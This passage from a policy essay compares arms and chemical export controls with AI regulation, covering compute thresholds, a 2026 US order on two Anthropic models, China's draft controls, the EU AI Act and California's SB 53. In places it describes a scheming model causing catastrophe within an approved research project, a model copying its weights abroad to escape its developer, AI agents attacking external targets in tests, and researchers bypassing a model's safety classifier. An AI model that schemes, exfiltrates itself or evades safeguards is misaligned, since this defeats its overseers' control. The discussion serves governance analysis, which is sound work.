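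### Missiles, and a drum of solvent

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an arrangement between countries that restrict exports of missiles and missile parts. It is close to a pure case of item-based control, in which a rule applies because of what an item is. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the most sensitive group, Category I, includes every complete rocket or drone that can carry a 500 kg payload 300 km or more. This covers satellite launchers as well as ballistic missiles, even if the buyer's purposes are peaceful. The *MTCR Handbook* describes a "strong presumption of denial" for exports in this category.

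The annex defines range as the greatest distance the design allows, with full tanks, the best trajectory and no wind. It leaves "operational restrictions" out of the calculation, so a seller can't take a missile out of Category I by programming it to stop after 250 km. Governments also have to consider the trade-off between payload and range. A rocket that carries 800 kg for 280 km would fly further with 500 kg, so its maker can't avoid Category I just by quoting the heavier load. A system that contains a Category I item also counts as Category I, unless nobody can separate, remove or duplicate that item.

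The US Commerce Control List is much broader and includes many ordinary commercial goods. One is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ballpoint ink and as a solvent for textile dyes, according to the hazardous-substance database Haz-Map. It is also an ingredient used to make mustard gas. A company that wants to export a drum of thiodiglycol has to consult entry 1C350 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

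| Part of entry 1C350 | What it means for the drum |
|---|---|
| Heading: chemicals that "may be used as precursors for toxic chemical agents" | The entry applies because of what somebody could make, even if this buyer makes ink |
| Item b.22, with a chemical registry number | The entry covers thiodiglycol by name, and any mixture that is at least 30% thiodiglycol by weight |
| Note on mixtures | The exporter may not dilute the contents just to get below 30%, and weaker mixtures fall under other entries |
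| Reasons for control | Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the destination; countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention always require one |
| Note on samples | In most countries, one buyer can receive up to 200 kg in a calendar year without a licence, but may not resell it |
| Note on consumer goods | A box of ballpoint pens needs no licence under this entry |
| Reference to Part 744 | Even a sample may need a licence because of who is buying it or why |

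Even a list entry can therefore depend on destination, quantity and packaging. Entry 1C298, for very pure graphite, also depends on the buyer's intended use. The Commerce Department licenses the graphite for most purposes, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses it if the buyer intends to use it in a reactor.

### Chemicals that are weapons because of their purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts every toxic chemical and precursor as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that don't depend on toxicity.

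The condition about types and quantities lets an inspector question a stated purpose without knowing the owner's intentions. If a factory uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink but buys 500 tonnes in a year, the owner would have to explain the excess. A store of mustard gas at the same factory would fail the condition because of its type, since making ink doesn't require mustard gas.

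The definition also covers chemicals that appear on no list. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water and is in none of the treaty's schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon when somebody fills a bomb with it. International investigators concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped chlorine on towns after Syria joined the convention in 2013. The treaty already prohibited this, so no amendment was needed.

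Article I of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention uses a similar test. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with equipment designed to deliver them in war. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that toxins such as ricin fall under both this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Inspectors can't use a purpose test to choose which of the world's many chemical plants to visit, so the chemical convention adds three lists, called schedules. Under Article II, these lists are for verification. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and have few if any peaceful uses. Each country may produce at most one tonne of them a year, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. When countries consider adding a chemical to Schedule 1, the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* (2019) requires them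 to consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon, or whether its potential for such use is high.

The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard gas to show how the lists relate. The gas is in Schedule 1, and two chemicals used to make it are in other schedules, thiodiglycol in part B of Schedule 2 and another in Schedule 3. Whether a chemical is legal also depends on its use. An ink maker may legally have thiodiglycol, while Syria's chlorine bombs were illegal even though chlorine is not on any schedule.

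Export lists include chemicals that the treaty's schedules do not. Of the 84 precursors in entry 1C350, 50 are in no schedule. Those 50 listings come from the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls on chemical and biological materials.

### How much is too much

For most scheduled chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a quantity above which a plant must declare its activity and a higher one above which it must accept inspections. The inspection rules, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, count what a plant produced, processed or consumed in any of the previous three years and what it expects to handle in the next. The inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, according to *Thresholds*, from India's national authority (NACWC). *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), guidance from the British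 authority (UKNA), gives the declaration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals.

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B, including thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

These thresholds determine when a plant must declare its chemicals and admit inspectors, not how much it may make or use. An ink maker can use 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year if it declares them and lets inspectors in. A plant that uses half a tonne doesn't have to declare anything, though the purpose test still applies. The one-tonne ceiling for Schedule 1, by contrast, limits the amount itself.

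The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a figure more closely tied to a catastrophe. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could build a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency plans its inspections so that it would probably notice if that much went missing. This depends on good accounts of the material, which omit anything the owner has hidden. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq was working on uranium enrichment at undeclared sites.

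### Why governments added catch-all rules

Brian Nilsson, then an official at the US Commerce Department, described the origin of American catch-all controls in a speech, *"Catch All" Controls* (2000). By the 1970s the United States had one of the broadest export control systems in the world, but weapons makers could still buy common goods that needed no licence. In the early 1980s the US government began requiring licences for any goods intended for nuclear weapons work, whether or not the goods were on a control list.

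At the end of the Cold War, Western governments shortened their export control lists to help trade. Individual US licences fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. But before and during the Gulf War, the United States discovered that Iraq was using low-level commercial goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

On July 1, 1990, the United States and its allies removed thirty categories of equipment from their common list, including a type of high-temperature furnace that was still as useful for making bombs as before. Iraq had ordered some of these furnaces. According to *Testimony* by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks arms-related exports, US officials believed the furnaces would have given Iraq a first-class production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. The White House stopped the shipment when the furnaces were already in crates.

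In December 1990, the White House announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which extended the nuclear catch-all rule to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. It also placed worldwide controls on 50 chemicals, so the government was lengthening one list while acknowledging that lists were not enough. *Tug of war over high-tech exports*, a Wisconsin Project account from the time, pointed out that the rules could affect large, respectable companies. The German defence firm MBB, for example, had helped Iraq make missiles.

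The current version is in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. Under *§ 744.4 Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), exporters need a licence for anything subject to the regulations if they know it will help make chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Nilsson explained that "know" includes having reason to believe, and gave a small bakery ordering a high-performance computer as an example of a warning sign. Over 95% of US exports at the time were subject to the regulations but not on the list, so this rule covered far more goods than the list did.

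Companies complained that they could not tell which buyers worried the US government, so it introduced what exporters call "is informed" notices. In such a notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a company that a particular shipment, or any shipment of certain goods to a certain buyer, needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will be used in weapons work or diverted to it. BIS does not have to show that the exporter knew of the risk. According to BIS's overview of Part 744, it can give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days, and the notice applies even to goods already in transit. A company that has received no notice must still act on what it knows.

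Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) works in much the same way. Exporters of unlisted goods need a licence if the authorities tell them that the goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for certain military uses in countries under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military items. Exporters who are aware of such a purpose must report it, and the authorities then decide whether to require a licence.

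Each member state may also require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. According to a table in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), Italy, Ireland and Sweden have done so, while France, Germany and Poland have not. An Italian company and a French company can therefore have different duties when selling the same pump to the same buyer, even if they have the same suspicions.

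### How each method fails

| Method | How people get around it | What a check requires | New technology | Role of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item list | Buy something just outside the entry | Identifying or measuring the item | Somebody must amend the list | Usually none |
| Purpose definition | Lie about the purpose | Finding out what the owner is doing, and why | Covered at once | Decisive |
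| End-use rule | Hide the real buyer | Investigating the buyer | Covered at once | Knowledge, suspicion or risk can be enough |
| Quantity threshold | Stay below it or hide stock | Weighing, and honest accounts | The figure may need to change | Only as evidence |

Lists are the easiest to check, because an exporter can look up a registry number without knowing anything about the buyer. They are also slow to change. In February 2020, the Australia Group decided to add precursors to its list. Four months later, BIS's *Implementation of the February 2020 Australia Group Intersessional Decisions* added 24 of them to entry 1C350. A smaller change took about six months. In July 2022, the group agreed to clarify that the list covers variants of a chemical with the same structural formula, such as versions labelled with a different isotope, which may have a different registry number. The Federal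 Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) put this into US law the following January.

For chemistry, a delay of four to six months in adding to a list is probably tolerable. Open models take about four to eight months to match closed ones, so an AI list with the same delay might add a dangerous ability around the time anyone could download a model that has it.

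Purpose definitions don't need updating in this way, but they depend on finding out what people are doing. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous biological weapons programme, partly inside an organisation that presented itself as a maker of civilian medicines. The convention's definition covered the programme, but the convention has no routine inspections that might have exposed it.

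Intent is also difficult to prove afterward. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large amounts of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iran and its own Kurdish population. A court in The Hague convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, some twenty years after the sales began. It acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of the regime's genocidal intent. Under a rule that depends on what a supplier knew, a conviction can come long after anyone could have stopped the shipment.

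End-use rules reduce this difficulty by accepting suspicion or risk in place of proof. But they require every exporter to investigate its buyers, and Nilsson conceded that they had sometimes burdened both government and industry. Germany used to give its exporters a simpler test, a list of sensitive countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) recounts that when Germany replaced this list with a new one in 1995 to match European rules, some Social Democrats worried about losing controls on exports to Algeria, China and India. The new list shrank steadily until Germany abolished it in 2013. A country list saves exporters from investigating each buyer, but it doesn't distinguish between a legitimate hospital and a weapons laboratory in the same country.

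### Capabilities and quantities of AI

The dual-use problem also applies to AI. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is useful to both the hospital's engineers and its attackers. The chemical convention can strictly limit the chemicals in Schedule 1 with little harm to peaceful work because they have so few peaceful uses. It is hard to think of a dangerous AI capability with so little peaceful value. The overlap is especially large in alignment research, since knowledge of how models deceive their overseers would probably also help an AI deceive its own.

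The MTCR's definition of range is a strong precedent for judging a model by its capabilities. It excludes operational restrictions, which a buyer could lift, just as a thief might remove a model's safeguards. But engineers can estimate a rocket's maximum range from its design, while nobody can yet estimate a model's maximum ability from its weights, and tests give only a lower bound.

The annex also fixes the conditions of the measurement, such as full tanks and no wind. A comparable definition for AI would have to specify the tools, the inference compute and the number of copies. It would also need a rule like the one on range and payload, since a developer can use the same computing power to run a few copies for a long time on each task or many copies briefly. A threshold that limited only the number of copies, or only the compute per copy, would be as easy to get around as a missile limit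 based on range with the heaviest possible payload.

Applied to AI, the MTCR's rule for parts would classify any product that contained a dangerous model as dangerous, unless nobody could remove the model from the product or copy it. Customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's servers cannot extract its weights, while anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 has the weights. The same model might therefore make one product dangerous and not another. However, the exception would apply only if thieves and the developer's own staff could not remove or copy the model either, so a hosted product would need very secure weights to qualify.

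The condition that quantities must fit the purpose transfers well to misuse and careless deployment of AI, where the relevant quantities are the number of copies and the amount of access. A laboratory that wants to test training methods on small models plausibly needs setting (b), with its hundred agents in a closed cluster, but not 100,000 agents with internet access. An auditor could notice the mismatch from logs without knowing anyone's motives, much as an inspector would notice 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol at a small ink factory. Stix and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they ask whether an email assistant needs to delete messages. The condition's weakness is that a very ambitious purpose, such as automating alignment research, justifies a large quantity.

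The nearest equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium would be *n*<sub>min</sub>, the smallest number of copies with a realistic chance of causing a catastrophe. Physics keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fairly stable, but *n*<sub>min</sub> can fall as models improve. The number of copies that a given amount of computing power can run also grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, according to Li's estimates for Epoch AI. If that continued, a cap on computing power that allowed 10,000 copies today would allow about 18,000 in a year and 31,000 in two. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the number of copies steady.

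### Copies that cost almost nothing

Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact, so counting the laboratory's files would not reveal the theft. Accounting can still work for chips, which are scarce physical objects. A regulator could use it to work out how many copies of a model somebody could run, but not who has the weights.

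Export law already covers transfers of this kind. Under the European regulation, sending software abroad electronically is an export, and so is making it available online to people outside the EU. These rules are difficult to enforce once a developer has published a model, because officials have no shipment to stop. American officials could stop Iraq's furnaces because they were in crates, and an "is informed" notice can halt a ship on its way.

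Pathogens are a closer comparison to AI models than chemicals are, because a small sample can grow into a large one. US export law accordingly lets a buyer receive up to 200 kg of the chemical thiodiglycol as a sample (entry 1C350), but controls pathogens and toxins "regardless of quantity or attenuation" (entry 1C351). An attenuated strain is a weakened one, and its nearest equivalent in AI is a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The case for ignoring that training is stronger than the case for ignoring attenuation, since people with the weights can often undo the training easily. Entry 1C351 excludes vaccines, which suggests that a similar rule for AI could exempt models too limited for anyone to turn into dangerous ones.

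The MTCR annex's exemption for general-purpose software "in the public domain" would also work badly for AI. The exemption makes sense for ordinary programs, since there is little point in restricting what everyone already has. But if it applied to model weights, a developer could escape control by publishing them, which cannot be undone. The same problem arises in export rules for AI models.

### An AI with a harmful purpose of its own

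The analogy with AI is weakest on intent. A chemical such as thiodiglycol has no aims, so a purpose test only has to cover people's intentions. Such a test would still cover most misuse of AI, but in an AI takeover the harmful purpose would be the AI's own.

Suppose a law allowed any AI system intended for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. A laboratory applies to run setting (c) for alignment research. The application meets the law's requirements because the purpose is peaceful, 100,000 agents is a reasonable number for such a large project, and nobody at the laboratory knows or suspects that the model is scheming. If the model is scheming and is capable enough, the approved project will cause the catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent.

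Legislators could extend the test to the AI's own intentions. Regulators would then need a reliable way to tell whether a capable AI has hidden aims, which is one of the main things alignment researchers are trying to find. Such a test would also give up the advantage of the window, where developers can use an AI without having to trust it. For loss of control, a rule based on capability and access is therefore a better guide than one based on purpose, even though the drafters of the chemical convention had good reasons to choose purpose for chemicals.

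The "is informed" notice is less affected by this difficulty than the other end-use rules, because BIS can issue one based on risk, without proving that anyone intends harm. A regulator with a similar power over AI could require approval for one model in one setting based on a worrying test, such as the AI Security Institute's runs in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. The regulator would not have to determine what the model was trying to do, or wait for somebody to add an ability to a list.

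The regulator can send such a notice only if it knows of a reason for concern. Intelligence agencies often help review export licences, according to Nilsson, and they can follow traces that a foreign buyer leaves, such as orders, payments and front companies. An AI that a laboratory uses only on its own servers has no buyer, so most of the evidence would have to come from the laboratory itself or from evaluators it had let in.

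## Export controls applied to AI models

The United States has applied export law to AI models twice, in a January 2025 rule and a June 2026 order, and China published its own draft controls in October 2026. The three measures differ in which models they cover.

### A control entry for model weights

The Biden administration announced its Interim Final Rule on AI Diffusion on January 13, 2025. Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New US Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) calls it a break from traditional practice because it required a licence for AI-related exports to any country, though on different terms for allies and embargoed states. The rule mainly concerned chips, but it also controlled the weights of AI models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, under a new Commerce Control List entry, 4E091. Training a model with that many operations would take about 290 days on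 ten thousand chips that each performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second.

The entry specified a controlled item, so an official could apply it without testing the model or asking about its intended use. The licensing terms, however, depended on who would receive the weights and where. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the entry covered only the weights. A developer would have needed permission to send them to a restricted foreign customer, but not to let the same customer use the model through a website.

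Training compute is a rough proxy for danger, and it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in January 2027. The later model would have the same abilities but fall outside the entry, unless officials had lowered the threshold.

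The entry did not cover published weights, so a developer who was refused a licence to export a model's weights to one foreign company could have published them for everyone. This mattered little at the time, because the leading open models were below the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, was trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The exemption would be harder to defend for a model like GLM-5.3, whose developer delayed publication because of the model's hacking ability.

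In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it in the meantime. So there is no record of how well a threshold for weights works in practice.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter forbade Anthropic to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check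 its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets officials require a licence because of a risk they have identified. Mayer Brown describes two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, which concerns the item. The other is a rule against exports that might be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which concerns the use and the user. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such diversion, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, but Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details.

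The order reached much further than its stated concern, which was Chinese and Russian military intelligence. That concern does not obviously justify barring a Canadian accountant, for example, and Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The order's treatment of access was also new. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought BIS lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

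### Why the order covered both versions

Fable and Mythos share their weights, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of them. Officials probably reasoned that if users can bypass Fable's safeguards, they effectively have access to Mythos. That would be a model-level judgement, much like the missile regime's practice of ignoring operational restrictions when measuring a rocket's range.

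The evidence for it looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers prompted Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, the researchers had shown a gap in Fable's safeguards without gaining access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

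The finding also provided no new evidence about Mythos 5, which relied on vetted users instead of Fable's safeguards. Applying the export controls to that version makes sense if officials were worried about the underlying model, or about any foreign access to it, but less sense if they were worried about one filter that could be bypassed.

Four members of the House of Representatives sent the Commerce Department a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office published. They asked whether other models had the same capability, including open models still in public use, and whether the department had evaluated all of them against the same standard. They also asked what would persuade it to lift the requirement. These questions would apply to any control based on capability. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's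 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, however, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. That explanation concerns the developer's conduct, so testing the model could not confirm or refute it.

### How the government lifted it

The government at first treated both versions the same way but later judged them separately. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because officials could approve its users one organisation at a time.

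Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both versions, citing BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. As far as anyone has disclosed, the weights had not changed, so any reduction in risk came from the safeguards, the choice of users and Anthropic's promises.

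According to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic's own account, which is more specific, says it promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. The company also promised to report significant bypasses quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

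Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process. It argued that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would essentially stop all frontier releases. This is a strong objection to the standard the June 12 order seemed to apply, because Anthropic doubts any company can currently make a model immune to such bypasses.

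### Whether a licensing system now exists

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events created a licensing system in practice. In *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026), he points out that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing frontier models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

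Conner had made this argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which holds that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. OpenAI had agreed to all this, but it had just seen the government issue an order against Anthropic, whose release had worried it.

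The administration says the framework is voluntary. The executive order that called for it, signed on June 2, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. However, the disclaimer applies only to what that section of the order authorises. It does not remove the Commerce Department's existing powers under export law, which Lutnick used ten days later. Companies can therefore have good reason to treat the framework as compulsory even if it is formally voluntary.

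Conner is right about the practical effect on those two releases, and the argument does not depend on political sympathies. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. But two cases in one month are limited evidence of a system. Under an ordinary licensing system, applicants would at least know what they had to show. For chips, the government publishes criteria such as processor speed. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar public screen for models, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. The detailed tests could stay classified.

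### China's draft

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Comments closed on November 15. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, including any already under way.

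The AI entries use several kinds of test. Two are based on capabilities. One prohibits the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other restricts the export of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which means exporters can apply for a licence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions two further prohibitions, one based on how a model was made and the other on its purpose. The first covers the core technology of models trained with key sensitive national data, and the second covers agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

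The line between the two hacking entries may be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because a model that finds flaws can often also write attacks on them. According to a ministry interview, *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (ifeng.com, 2026), most of the 40 entries have specific technical indicators, which might settle some of these cases.

What makes something an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for Xinhua, give the ministry's answers for the common ways of selling AI abroad:

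| How a foreign customer gets the AI | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| The company installs the model on computers abroad | Needs a licence |
| The company installs it abroad in its own cloud | Can get an automatic licence |
| The customer uses it through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| The customer runs a lightweight version on a local device | Not covered |

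The Chinese approach is almost the opposite of the June order, which treated remote use as an export. There is a good reason for it, since a company has more control over a model it hosts than over a customer's copy. But the exemption for local devices does not fit this reasoning well, because the customer gets a copy, though a weaker one. And a foreign criminal could still use a hosted model to look for flaws in hospital software, unless the company stopped them.

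The controls exclude technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Publishing restricted technology for the first time counts as an export but qualifies for automatic licensing, which the ministry describes as close to immediate. So the draft would probably not stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a restricted model, though the government would learn of the release. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

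### When nothing leaves the laboratory

| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 order | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Unpublished weights above a compute threshold | Two named models | 23 AI technologies |
| Use | None in the entry | Military intelligence, as the reason for the order | Part of some entries, such as agents for defence |
| User | Terms vary with the recipient | Every foreign national | Anyone outside China |
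| Access | Transfer of the weights | Any, including remote use | Transfer or installation abroad |

Suppose a developer runs setting (c) in its own data centre, with 100,000 agents that can change the next model's training code. The developer has no customers for the model and keeps the weights in the country.

The 2025 rule would have applied if the developer had sent the weights to a data centre abroad. It would not have covered setting (c) as long as the weights stayed in the United States, no matter how many agents there were or what they could do. It also would not have covered the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face during an internal test, if no weights left the country.

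Inside the laboratory, the June order restricted only staff who were foreign nationals. For two weeks, a Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic needed a licence to use Mythos 5 at all, while an American colleague could have run any number of agents on it without one. An AI agent is not a foreign national, so the agents' use of the laboratory's computers would not have counted as an export. In setting (c), such an order could slow alignment research by removing some of the people who do or oversee it, without stopping the agents.

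China's draft would ban the export of agents built for defence and critical infrastructure, where a failure could do a great deal of harm. The ministry lists keeping AI under human control among its aims, but the ban would not limit what these agents may do within China. The draft would apply if the developer sold the technology to a foreign company. The interim registration rules also apply if a foreign owner takes control of it.

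Export controls might help a little to prevent a model from escaping its developer's control. If a model copied its weights to a server abroad, that would be an unlicensed transfer, so a developer worried about penalties would have one more reason to secure its network. But the model would not apply for a licence first, and officials would probably learn of the transfer only after it had happened.

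Anthropic's promises to the government address the danger more directly than any of the export controls do, because testers will get access to some models before broad release. But a company may use a model internally for months before its planned release, and automated research would happen during that time. Export controls could make this internal risk worse. A company that can't sell access to its best model has spare chips, and it may well use them to run more copies of that model on its own research.

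## What AI laws regulate: models, systems, uses or companies

A duty in an AI safety law can depend on the model, the system built around it, what someone uses it for, or the company that made it, and most of these laws combine several of these criteria. They can also cover a laboratory's use of its best model for its own research, which export rules mostly do not cover.

### Two sets of rules in the European Union

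The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for systems with particular purposes. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties, including assessing and reducing that risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, sets out how a model gets this label. One way is to have "high impact capabilities", as measured by tests and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though the provider can contest this. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above this threshold, although it was below the one in the 2025 American export rule.

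The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* gives examples, such as the model's autonomy, scalability and tool access, and how many businesses and people use it. Several of these depend on how the model is deployed. Suppose that two companies train identical models with slightly less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations each. One offers its model to a few thousand people through a chat window, while the other gives its model a browser and sells it to 50 million. The Commission could designate only the second model, even though the weights are the same. In its guidance on AI agents, the AI Act Service Desk confirms that autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" in designating a model.

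The high-risk rules apply to a system because of its intended purpose, whichever model it uses. A system that decides which emergency patients a hospital treats first is high-risk, but a system that uses the same model to write the hospital's newsletter is not. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

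Neither set of rules clearly covers automated research inside a laboratory. AI research is not on the Act's list of high-risk purposes, so doing it would not make the hypothetical model in setting (c) high-risk, even with 100,000 agents that can change training code. The rules for models also have a gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII*, excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A laboratory that kept its strongest model to itself could argue that the model was not yet covered, however many agents it ran.

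### A code for models that includes their surroundings

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to comply with the Act. According to one of its recitals, the chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". But under the same recital, providers should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that people may combine with the model, and the computing power available for running it. This is close to the product-safety standard of foreseeable misuse.

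Providers that sign the code also agree to run quick evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose the points themselves, and the code suggests basing them on factors such as training compute, user access, inference compute and affordances. A developer who moved a model from setting (a) to setting (c) could therefore have to evaluate it again, even without further training. So although the code applies only to models, the assessment it requires is largely system-level.

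The code goes further than the Act on internal use. A signatory's safety framework has to take account of models it is developing or using, as well as those it sells. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached. A laboratory would need this sort of forecast to plan around the end of the window. However, the code sets no fixed deadline for the full risk assessment before internal use. The assessment must be done before the model goes on the market, but by then the company may have been using the model for research for months.

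### California and Illinois

California's SB 53 is easier to apply to a laboratory's own research. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

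SB 53 defines an AI *model* as "an engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. The EU uses almost the same words to define an AI *system*. Both definitions closely resemble the OECD wording that, according to Sun and colleagues, blurred the distinction between models and systems.

The law's "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

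- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
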